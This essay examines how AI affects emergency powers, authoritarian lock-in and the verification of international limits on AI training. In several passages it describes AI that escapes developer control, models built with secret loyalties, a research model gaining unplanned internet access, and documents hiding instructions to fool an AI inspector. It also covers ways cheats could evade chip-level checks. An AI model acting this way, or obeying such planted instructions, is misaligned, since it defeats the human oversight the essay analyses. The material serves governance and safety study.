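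Courts and sunset clauses can still work however cheap monitoring becomes, but only if people care enough to sue or vote against renewal. A lockdown disrupts everyone's life, whereas software that checks phone records in the background disrupts few people, so legislators have less reason to let the power to use it expire. Israel's parliament resisted phone tracing after a year and a half of lawsuits and public argument, but it might have easily approved a less visible programme.

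Stronger sunset clauses could make up for some of this. In 2004 the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed that each renewal of an emergency require a larger majority than the last, rising to 80 per cent, so that a minority could end it. Legislatures could also apply Norway's test and refuse renewal unless the agency publishes evidence that the measure works. This evidence should be easy to produce because automated systems can record every check and its result.

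### Emergencies about AI itself

A government might also declare an emergency because of AI, for example if a model escaped its developer's control or helped criminals shut down hospitals. The government might then want to halt the model, give orders to its developer, or take over the computing power used to train and run AI systems. It could use some existing laws to do this, although lawmakers wrote most of them with other dangers in mind.

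| Law | What it allows | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Production Act (1950) | The president can make companies put government orders first and can allocate scarce materials and services | The order must serve national defence |
| US Communications Act (1934) | The president can close or take over wire communication facilities | Needs a proclaimed war or threat of war, and ends within six months after it |
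| UK Civil Contingencies Act (2004) | Ministers can issue emergency regulations, including to confiscate property | Parliament must approve within seven days, and regulations lapse after 30 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Developers can challenge fines in court |

It is unclear how far the American laws reach. President Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make companies report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the same Act against Anthropic to get a model without the company's restrictions, so a law that could be used to contain AI can also be used to remove its limits. A president also cannot simply seize data centres. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over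 steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

Lawmakers proposed more specific powers in 2025. US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to keep the most advanced models off the market unless their developers joined a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. In Britain, the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring large data centres under regulation and let ministers give regulated firms orders on national security grounds. California passed a milder law that makes developers report serious safety incidents, within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but does not let officials halt a model.

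Some of the pressures that ended pandemic measures would not apply to an order to halt AI systems. The order would cover a few companies instead of millions of households, so enforcing it would cost little and would not exhaust anyone's staff. The companies would resist, since they would lose revenue every day and can afford good lawyers. But a court would struggle to judge the danger if the evidence were secret, as in Israel's Omicron case.

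It would also be hard to say when the emergency was over. Published statistics showed Covid cases rising and falling, but once developers know how to build a dangerous model, the knowledge remains, and building another gets cheaper. A power that lasts "until the danger has passed" could therefore last indefinitely. The British limit of 30 days is safer because ministers must make their case again, although they can reissue the regulations each time. An independent technical body with access to the secret evidence could tell legislators whether the danger still justified the order. If so, legislators could pass an ordinary law with its own limits and appeals, which takes longer but avoids a permanent state of emergency.

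## Could cheap enforcement make a government permanent?

Emergency powers can outlast an emergency, but voters, courts or a new leader can still take them away. Some researchers fear that AI could cause lock-in, a state of affairs in which a government or a set of rules becomes very hard to change, possibly for good. Every government so far has depended on large numbers of people who could turn against it. The argument for lock-in is that AI could end that dependence:

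1. Governments fall through revolt, defection by insiders, a ruler's death, economic failure or pressure from abroad.
2. AI could help police find the organisers of a revolt before it begins.
3. AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse orders.
4. AI could keep pursuing a ruler's aims after the ruler dies.
5. A government with such AI could survive economic failure and hold off foreign rivals.
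6. That government could therefore last indefinitely.

The direct evidence so far concerns only the claim about finding organisers, and most of it comes from China. The claims about replacing soldiers and outliving a ruler are forecasts about AI that no government has yet.

### How rulers lose power

Coups overthrow more dictators than popular uprisings do. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, popular uprisings removed 32, and foreign intervention removed 16. Another 30 gave way to public pressure for democracy, and 20 were assassinated.

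Suppose a regime has a 5 per cent chance of falling each year, divided among these causes in the same proportions. If the yearly risk r stays constant, the regime lasts 1/r years on average, and its chance of surviving N years is (1 − r)^N.

| Threats removed | Yearly risk | Average lifespan | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20 years | 0.6% |
| Uprisings | 4.5% | 22 years | 1% |
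| Coups | 1.6% | 62 years | 20% |
| Coups and uprisings | 1.1% | 92 years | 33% |
| Everything except foreign intervention | 0.26% | 380 years | 77% |

On these numbers, preventing every uprising would extend the regime's life by only about two years. The ruler would gain far more from controlling generals and ministers. Even a regime that only foreign intervention could topple would probably fall within a few centuries, so a government would have to block every way it could fall to become permanent.

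The 5 per cent figure is invented, and the causes are not fully separate. Mass protests often persuade generals to stage a coup, so a government that prevented uprisings would also prevent some coups.

### Face recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether face recognition helps the Chinese government prevent unrest. They combined records of police contracts with 9,267 reports of local unrest between 2014 and 2020. After unrest, local police bought more face recognition, mostly in the following quarter, along with more high-resolution cameras.

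Beraja and colleagues found that when the weather made protest more likely, there was less unrest in prefectures (large administrative districts) whose police had already acquired more face recognition than in those whose police had less. They used weather because it does not depend on what the police have bought. Simply comparing unrest in places with more and less of the technology would be misleading, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Face recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. This suggests that the effect came from police use of face recognition rather than from some general feature of places that buy a lot of technology.

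This is good evidence that police technology reduced unrest, but only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests. The rest were demands and threats, such as calls for a boycott. The records come from news reports, so they would miss unrest that nobody dared to report. Police who bought face recognition also bought cameras, so it is hard to tell how much the AI contributed. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. Their data end before November 2022, when protests against lockdowns spread across several heavily monitored cities.

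### From welfare to arrests

A government that can identify its opponents may also have less reason to please everyone else. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) describes a dictator whose subjects hide their opinions out of fear. Unable to tell committed opponents from the merely unhappy, the dictator has to spend on welfare and public services to win general support. Better surveillance lets the dictator arrest the committed opponents and spend less on everyone else.

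Whether welfare or repression is cheaper depends on how accurately the police can identify organisers. Suppose a ruler can keep a million people quiet either by spending £10 on each, which costs £10 million, or by jailing 1,000 organisers at £5,000 each, which costs £5 million. If only one in ten of the people the police pick out is an organiser, they have to jail 10,000 people to catch them all. That costs £50 million, which makes welfare the cheaper option.

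Xu tested the theory on China's Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a blacklist bought a ticket to Beijing to petition the government, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the trip. About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005, and some 280 finished later.

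After 2005, public security spending in counties in the early prefectures rose 11.6 per cent relative to spending in the other counties. Adjusting for each county's spending in the previous year gives an estimate of 3.6 per cent, and reweighting the comparison counties to match earlier trends gives 6.9 per cent. Xu treats 3.6 and 11.6 per cent as the lower and upper bounds.

To study the second phase, which added street cameras, Xu compared about 660 pilot counties with the rest, using records of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017. Surveillance increased arrests of activists and reduced the provision of welfare and other public goods, as the theory predicts.

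The spending result has weaknesses. The early prefectures had won awards for finishing on time, so their police may have been more ambitious anyway. The spending data cover only two years after completion, and security budgets also pay for fighting ordinary crime. The detention records are a useful second test because they do not depend on budgets.

Local security spending rose in Xu's data even though detection became cheaper and the central government paid for most of the surveillance system, so repression did not become cheaper overall. Police who can find more opponents have more people to watch and arrest. Beraja and colleagues, studying later years and better technology, found that police forces with more face recognition later hired fewer staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. AI may therefore save some of the labour that earlier surveillance created.

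Neither study measured whether surveillance helps a regime survive, and the effect of surveillance on the public may not last. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that monitoring makes people in China more obedient at first, partly because they police themselves and one another, but that the effect fades as they get used to being watched and reassess the risk. If so, a government that wants lasting obedience has to keep punishing people, which takes more work than watching them.

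### Soldiers and officials who refuse

A ruler needs other people to carry out orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, and the security forces massed in the city let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament for the leaders of a coup, which collapsed within three days.

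Refusing an order does not always stop it, because a government can often find somebody else to carry it out. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The army replaced and later jailed him, and other officers led the assault.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI loyal to one person. Somebody could also build secret loyalties into models that the rest of the government trusts, or a small group could keep the most powerful AI to itself and use it to plan a takeover. The paper is about how people might seize power, but a loyal AI workforce would be just as useful for keeping it.

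A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to hide. If a plan needs 500 people and each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is less than 1 per cent (0.99^500). If AI reduces the number to 20, that chance rises to 82 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because real conspirators influence one another. A ruler who needs few helpers can also choose them more carefully.

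AI is much closer to replacing officials than soldiers. It can already read intercepted messages and draft orders, but governments still need people to make arrests and to supply and repair their weapons. For now, a ruler who dismissed most of the police could no longer deal with anyone who resisted.

AI can also refuse orders. Claude has already turned down some requests from a US government agency, and developers could train models to reject orders to help with a coup, as Davidson and his co-authors recommend. Every copy of such a model would tend to refuse the same order, which would be a stronger check than refusals by a few brave officers. But whoever controls the training could remove that refusal from every copy at once. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore also want independent checks for secret loyalties, and they want more than one group to have access to powerful AI.

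### Rule after the ruler's death

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks totalitarian governments have been short-lived largely because of succession. In extracts published by Econlib (2005), he points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people lead fairly normal lives after Mao. He concludes that "succession is the key to longevity" and that the great danger from technology is anything that solves the problem of succession.

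A ruler's death usually changes a regime without ending it. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92 per cent of cases. In Caplan's examples, the Communist Party likewise stayed in power after both deaths, but its policies became much less brutal. AI that preserved a dead ruler's aims would matter mostly because it could prevent that softening.

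*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, concludes that AI could let an institution pursue almost any aims for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. People forget or reinterpret a founder's wishes, but computers can store a detailed description of them and use backup copies to correct errors. AI systems that understood the description could apply it to new situations and detect rebellion.

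The paper argues that this is technically feasible but does not claim that it is likely. The institution would need AI that reliably does what its makers intend, and today's methods for ensuring that are imperfect. It would also need "uncontested military and economic dominance" so that no outsider could overthrow it.

Nobody has a good way to estimate the probability. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) considers whether a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand more. He put the chance at 5 per cent, according to Econlib (2008), and admitted that this involved guesswork. Holden Karnofsky thinks AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he calls lock-in a weak point of his own case and describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

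### Would a ruler know enough?

A ruler can watch everyone and still misunderstand the country. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI could worsen this misunderstanding in autocracies. Democracies learn about their mistakes from elections, protests and a free press. An autocrat who suppresses these may rely on AI trained on censored writing and on records kept by frightened officials. The AI's output then reinforces what the ruler already believes, and decisions based on it produce more distorted data.

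Xu instead expects digital surveillance to give dictators better information. The two views are compatible, because knowing who opposes the government is different from knowing whether its policies work. Phone records can help police find the organiser of a protest without revealing that a bank is about to fail. Automatic sensors can correct some false reports, as China's air monitors did, but only about things that somebody has decided to measure.

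A government with bad information governs worse, but it may still survive. North Korea's famine in the 1990s killed at least hundreds of thousands of people, and the Kim family, which has ruled since 1948, stayed in power without advanced AI. Economic failure brings down a government only if people can act on their anger, and surveillance makes that harder. Bad information is more dangerous to a government when it concerns the army's loyalty or a foreign enemy's strength.

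### Rivalry between states

Caplan thinks foreign competition makes the succession problem harder to solve. A totalitarian state could keep its future leaders loyal by isolating them from foreign ideas, but it would then fall behind its rivals. If it let them learn from abroad, they might lose faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals and could avoid this choice. For that reason, Caplan considers moves towards world government the great political danger.

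Evidence from China suggests that repression and innovation can go together. Beraja and colleagues found that companies which won police contracts after local unrest produced 48.6 per cent more software within two years, including products for ordinary businesses. They also became three times as likely to start exporting. Government contracts bring companies data and money. The study covers one industry that police are especially keen to support, so it does not show that an isolated country could keep up in everything. But AI that did more of a country's research would weaken Caplan's dilemma further, because fewer people would need contact with foreign ideas.

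The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein object that the strong version of lock-in assumes a level of dominance never seen in history. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), they argue that the important question is how any institution could become so dominant. Elections, the separation of powers and individual rights exist partly to prevent this, and the two see no obvious reason why groups with different values would agree to give them up.

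This is a strong reply to the idea that a democracy might agree to lock itself in, but a coup does not need such agreement. The reply also applies less to countries that are already autocracies. A government can last a very long time without dominating the world if nuclear weapons deter invasion and its neighbours prefer stability.

### What citizens and AI could do

A ruler who needs people's labour and taxes has a reason to keep them reasonably content. Some researchers whom Goldstein and Salib cite fear that a government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies could lose this reason, much as some oil states can ignore their citizens. Goldstein and Salib reply that those states own the oil themselves. If citizens own the AI, the government still depends on them for tax, and they could threaten to stop production. But a state that owned the AI outright would be much closer to the oil states.

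People could also use AI against the government. Goldstein and Salib suggest that future technology may give ordinary citizens access to powerful weapons, so leaders would have more to fear from a revolt. That would strengthen society in the contest that Acemoglu and Robinson describe, but it would also give governments a popular reason to monitor everyone. Less dangerous tools, such as software for communicating secretly or documenting abuses, could help opponents without giving governments the same excuse. But the government would probably still have more computing power, and it can arrest people for using forbidden software.

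AI systems might also have aims of their own. Goldstein and Salib think this could bring them into conflict with the leaders who rely on them, as can happen with soldiers and officials. This is a problem for a ruler who wants to replace people with machines, but AI that stopped obeying a dictator would not necessarily return power to the public.

### Policies that become hard to remove

A policy can become locked in even when governments change. Once a monitoring system is running, its staff depend on it for their jobs, suppliers earn money from it, and other agencies start using its data. Each group has a reason to oppose closing it, while most of the people it monitors barely notice it. This is one way a ratchet like the one Higgs described could work without a new crisis.

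China's face-recognition industry shows how large a stake suppliers can have in enforcement. Beraja and colleagues counted 28,023 public security contracts among 1,095 companies, an average of nearly 26 each. Police can also come to depend on the software. A force that hires fewer officers because software does some of their work would be short of staff without it.

AI systems may be particularly hard to remove when they are split among many organisations and nobody is clearly responsible for them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China, including Flock's licence-plate readers, and argues that spreading accountability this way helps the systems become entrenched. If one town cancels its Flock contract, its residents' cars will still pass cameras in the next town. The comparison relies on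 public information about often secretive systems and does not measure how long they last.

Voters can reverse this kind of lock-in if they care enough. Americans have rejected traffic cameras in dozens of local votes, and Norway's regulator stopped a national tracing app within months of its launch. Reversal gets harder as agencies lose the staff and skills to work without the system. Governments can make it easier by signing shorter contracts, keeping some trained staff and requiring agencies to show that they could still do the job without it.

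A locked-in policy can also make a ruler harder to remove. A democratic government might build a camera network to catch dangerous drivers and keep it because closing it would be expensive. If a later leader wanted to stay in power unlawfully, the cameras, the database and the contracts would already be in place.

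## Can the same tools make rules on powerful AI enforceable?

Monitoring that helps a ruler stay in power might also help governments control dangerous inventions. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that some technologies might be so destructive and easy to use that governments could control them only by watching everyone. Powerful AI may be easier to control, because building it takes expensive hardware that governments can count and inspect.

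### Watching everyone

Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments can guard, but governments could not guard all the world's glass and metal. Harsh penalties would not be enough either, because a few people would destroy a city even if they would die doing it, so the police would have to stop them before they acted.

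Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at preventing crimes and cooperating with one another. To show what such policing might involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP in total.

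The system's mistakes could be a bigger problem than its price. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, which would mean at least 8,000 people worldwide. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 each year, it would flag 800,000 innocent people, or about a hundred for every real threat. Bostrom expects the public would accept jailing innocent people at that ratio once bombs had destroyed a few major cities.

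He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but argues that nobody should be confident it is false, and he deliberately leaves out the arguments against such surveillance. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He claims that a general defence against every invention of this kind would require it. He suggests narrower controls for particular inventions. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own machines.

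### Watching a few chokepoints

Training a leading AI model is much easier to notice than wiring up a battery, because it takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. A few companies design those chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced ones. A government could therefore monitor chip makers, large data centres and leading laboratories without monitoring anyone else.

If countries agreed to limit AI development, each would want a way to verify that the others were complying. *Summary* (2026), by MIRI, a research institute that studies how to halt AI development, says it would help to know where AI chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting AI can do.

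Suppose the agreement bans training any model with more than 10^25 calculations without approval. Leading models already use far more than that. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes how inspectors could detect a breach:

1. Governments register every specialised AI chip when it leaves the factory and record each change of owner.
2. At random moments, software built into the chip saves a snapshot of the part of the model it is training. It also stores a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the snapshot.
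3. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors test whether this record could have produced the snapshots.
4. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips. They check the serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for tampering.

The snapshots have to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could briefly load a harmless model. Inspectors have to see the chips in person because a well-funded owner could defeat the built-in security, and most ways of doing so leave physical damage.

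### How many inspectors would it take?

Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in an illegal run. If a share q of all chips holds evidence of the run, and inspectors check s chips at random, their chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^s

Shavit assumes a world with 10 million AI chips, each capable of about 2.6 × 10^20 calculations a day. To finish a run of 10^25 calculations in a month, a developer would need about 1,300 of them. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of those chips would save at least one during the month. So q, the share of all chips that would have saved a snapshot from the run, is about 0.012 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance of detection requires roughly 19,000 inspections a month, or 230,000 a year.

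If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the whole world needs about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, had 280 in 2021. Larger runs are even easier to catch because they use more chips. A run of 10^27 calculations would use a hundred times as many, so two or three inspectors could be enough.

These figures leave out the staff who would examine training records. They also hold only if inspectors know about every chip. A hidden data centre would never appear in the sample. Companies had also already sold hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features. Shavit has no reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt at first. Once somebody has trained an illegal model, they can copy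 it without leaving a trace on the monitored chips.

### What exists and what is still a design

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks, so that a cheat who defeats one still has to get past the others. Three use technology: security features inside chips, devices that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

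If each layer had a 50 per cent chance of catching a breach, and the layers were independent, the six together would have a 98 per cent chance of catching it. But a cheat will look for the kind of breach that the fewest layers can detect. If only intelligence agencies could find a secret data centre, a cheat who built one would have a 50 per cent chance of being caught.

| Part of the system | State in late 2026 | Main weakness |
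|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower schemes and interviews | Could start quickly | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Satellite images and spying | In use for other purposes | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |
| Chips that keep data secret while processing it | On sale | Their makers did not design them to resist great powers |
| Devices that copy data between chips | Prototypes | Nobody has proved them at scale |
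| Power meters that reveal hidden work | Early research | Small breaches fall within the margin of error |
| Random snapshots of models in training | Design | Chip makers would have to build them in |
| Data centre that rival states run jointly | Design | Needs political agreement and very strong security |

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two of the prototypes. Amodo, an engineering firm, is fitting network devices to a rack of Nvidia H200 chips so that a separate computer can repeat some of the calculations and compare the results. Lucid Computing is running tests on racks of older H100 chips. A government-funded team tries to defeat Lucid's checks and publishes the results, including the failures. Both companies would benefit from more spending on verification, so publishing the failures is a useful safeguard.

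Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Verification devices outside the chip might take only months to design and install. New features inside the chip would take years, partly because nobody can inspect the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. A country could therefore never be sure that a rival's chip had no hidden functions. They expect only limited checks on AI weapons even after five years, because armies will not want to reveal how those weapons work.

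The history of arms control suggests that better verification can make new agreements possible. Harack and colleagues note that new ways of checking missiles helped bring about the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. But the treaty also depended on Mikhail Gorbachev letting American inspectors into Soviet bases, which earlier Soviet leaders had resisted.

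### Finding the chips

Location checks are the closest to being required by law. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require exporters to fit advanced chips with a mechanism that shows whether someone has smuggled them to a banned destination such as China.

One way to check a chip's location is to send it a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away but cannot make it seem nearer. A smuggler might still extract the chip's secret key and have another machine answer from an approved location.

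The industry disagrees about whether chip tracking is practical. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that a trade group to which Nvidia belongs called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him that chip tracking was feasible. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

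The bill may not require location signals at all. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version a House committee passed in March, which would let the Commerce Department choose "periodic" audits instead and give it up to a year to impose any requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that audits should be unannounced, as nuclear inspections can be. The objection is fair because Shavit's calculation also depends on owners not knowing which chips inspectors will check.

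Congressional leaders planned to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed. The Chip Security Act was one of the three bills under discussion in November, but Congress had not yet released the final text.

Even a strict version would show only where a chip is, not what its owner trains on it. It would also be an American tool aimed at China, and Beijing has already denounced the chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). An agreement between the two countries would need checks that both had helped design.

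### AI inspectors

Finding out what a developer has trained requires examining its code, data and models, which are among its most valuable secrets. A human inspector might remember them and pass them on. In 2020 Andrew Trask and colleagues used the term "structured transparency" for arrangements that let people learn what they need from information without exposing the rest. An airport sniffer dog does roughly this when it alerts officers to explosives in a bag without showing them what else is inside.

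Cryptography already lets people answer some simple questions without revealing the underlying data, such as which of two companies has more money. But it can't easily be used to judge whether a set of documents would teach a model to design weapons. In 2025 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues proposed giving harder questions like this to a capable AI model that both sides trust. The model would read the secret material in a sealed computing environment, output only the kind of answer agreed in advance and keep no memory of what it had read.

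The jointly run data centre that Harack and colleagues describe could host such an inspector. During training, the developer's hardware would produce codes that record which data it used without revealing the data. The developer would later bring the data to the joint centre, where the codes would prove that nobody had changed it. The other country would bring its tests. These may have to stay secret too, because a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may contain some of that knowledge, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. Both countries would learn only whether the developer had followed the rule.

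The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have already demonstrated a simpler version. Ben Harack's *AI Verification* (2026) describes how they inspected a program together and then ran it on data that each kept private. Harack thinks this could work at scale now for commercial models, using features of recent Nvidia chips. He would not rely on it to protect state secrets from the United States or China.

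An AI inspector could settle a dispute between governments only under demanding conditions:

- Both sides can examine the model and confirm that the computer is running that exact version.
- The developer hands over genuine and complete material, instead of showing one harmless run and hiding another.
- Only the agreed answers leave the sealed environment, and the parties limit the number of questions. One yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but thousands of well-chosen questions could reveal a lot.
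- The model judges correctly, even when one side is trying to deceive it.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. A developer could hide instructions in its documents telling the inspector to approve them. Whoever trained the inspector could have given it a secret loyalty, and nobody can yet rule this out by examining a model. Each country could instead supply its own inspector and treat an objection from either as an alarm. But if each inspector wrongly objects in 1 per cent of honest cases, 500 checks a year would produce about ten false accusations. To resolve those, people would probably have to look at some of the secrets the system was meant to protect.

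### Controls inside the laboratories

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*).

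A company can slow its own work without a treaty. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days that autumn, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company's leading models now train without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also requires safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. It reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release.

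OpenAI's halt system shows that stopping a model can be quick and cheap while the model runs on its developer's machines. But OpenAI writes the system's rules, enforces them and decides when to order a halt, so other companies and governments have little way of knowing whether it follows them. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI had used to monitor its internal AI agents.

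In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). The compact is still only a proposal, and countries could agree to independent checks long before anyone has the technology to carry them out on a rival's most secret models.

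### When a dangerous run no longer needs many chips

Chokepoints work only while dangerous AI needs a lot of hardware, and the computing power needed for any given AI capability keeps falling. If better methods cut the computing power needed to train a dangerous model by two-thirds each year, a run that once took 1,300 chips for a month would take about 50 after three years. Catching it would require 27 times as many inspections, or about 6,300 inspectors instead of 232. Fifty chips would also fit in a small office, so inspectors would have to look in far more places.

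If that continued, the world would move closer to the one Bostrom fears, in which governments have to watch almost everyone. Shavit leaves personal computers out of his system because he thinks policing them would be unacceptable. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to spread training across many small data centres. They think verification could still work, though it would have to cover those centres too. Limits on hardware are therefore likely to delay dangerous AI rather than prevent it for good.

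A limit on computing power can also fail to prevent harm even if everyone obeys it. Baker and colleagues stress that checking whether a developer stayed below a threshold does not show that the threshold prevents harm. A developer could keep to a limit on training compute and still make a model more dangerous by letting it reason for longer or giving it better tools.

### Who inspects the inspectors?

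An authority that can inspect every large training run could steal companies' secrets or obstruct its critics. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising it, so companies have reason to worry about giving a government more power over their work. Baker and colleagues are especially wary of chips that refuse to run forbidden programs, because whoever controls the blocking mechanism could shut down a rival's data centres. They suggest that several parties should have to approve any such action, and that inspections should cover only very large computing projects.

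Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a broader objection in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They accept that some controls are modest, such as limits on chip exports and voluntary testing before release. But rivals can match the best models within months, and anyone can download open models. They argue that a government determined to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would have to restrict those models too, and perhaps license each release or control where researchers may travel. It would then face pressure to do the same for the next technology.

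They cite encryption as a warning. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later lifted most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online shopping and banking.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could help hospitals, schools and power companies find and fix flaws in their software, pay experts who report flaws, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. These measures work wherever an attack comes from and do not restrict AI companies. They admit that the US government has been poor at building resilience because it requires many agencies to cooperate, whereas a president can act alone in ordering a company to do something.

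Kapoor and Narayanan are right that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. They go too far in saying that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, because training the most capable models still takes thousands of chips. Controls and resilience also support each other. If controls delay a dangerous capability by six months, hospitals have six months to repair their systems, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree that short delays can help defenders. Resilience offers less protection against harm that spreads faster than people can respond. Their essay concerns people misusing AI, and stronger hospital software would do little about a model that had escaped its developer's control.

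### Easier to watch than a quarantine, harder to deter

A limit on AI training would be easier to monitor than a quarantine. Like an emergency order to halt AI systems, it would cover a few companies instead of millions of households, and most of those companies' chips are in large buildings. People in quarantine may also need help with meals and childcare, which governments would not have to provide to enforce a training limit.

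The incentive to cheat is much stronger, though, than it is for someone who might gain a day's wages by breaking quarantine. Suppose a secret training run would earn a company £50 billion and inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of catching it. By Becker's condition, the penalty would have to exceed about £56 billion, which could bankrupt the company. Fines of any size might fail to deter a government that expected a military advantage. Inspectors would do better to stop the run before it finished, which Shavit's design allows if they check for smaller amounts of training and sample chips continuously.

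Governments are also far better at evasion than travellers who left their phones at home to dodge quarantine checks. A state could bribe inspectors, build a data centre underground or tamper with chips before they leave the factory.

Quarantine can also tolerate more failures. If 95 per cent of infected travellers stay at home, quarantine still prevents most of the infections they would have caused. A single secret training run could defeat a ban on a dangerous kind of AI, because whoever carried it out could copy the finished model as often as they liked. Shavit's 232 inspectors would miss one such run in ten.
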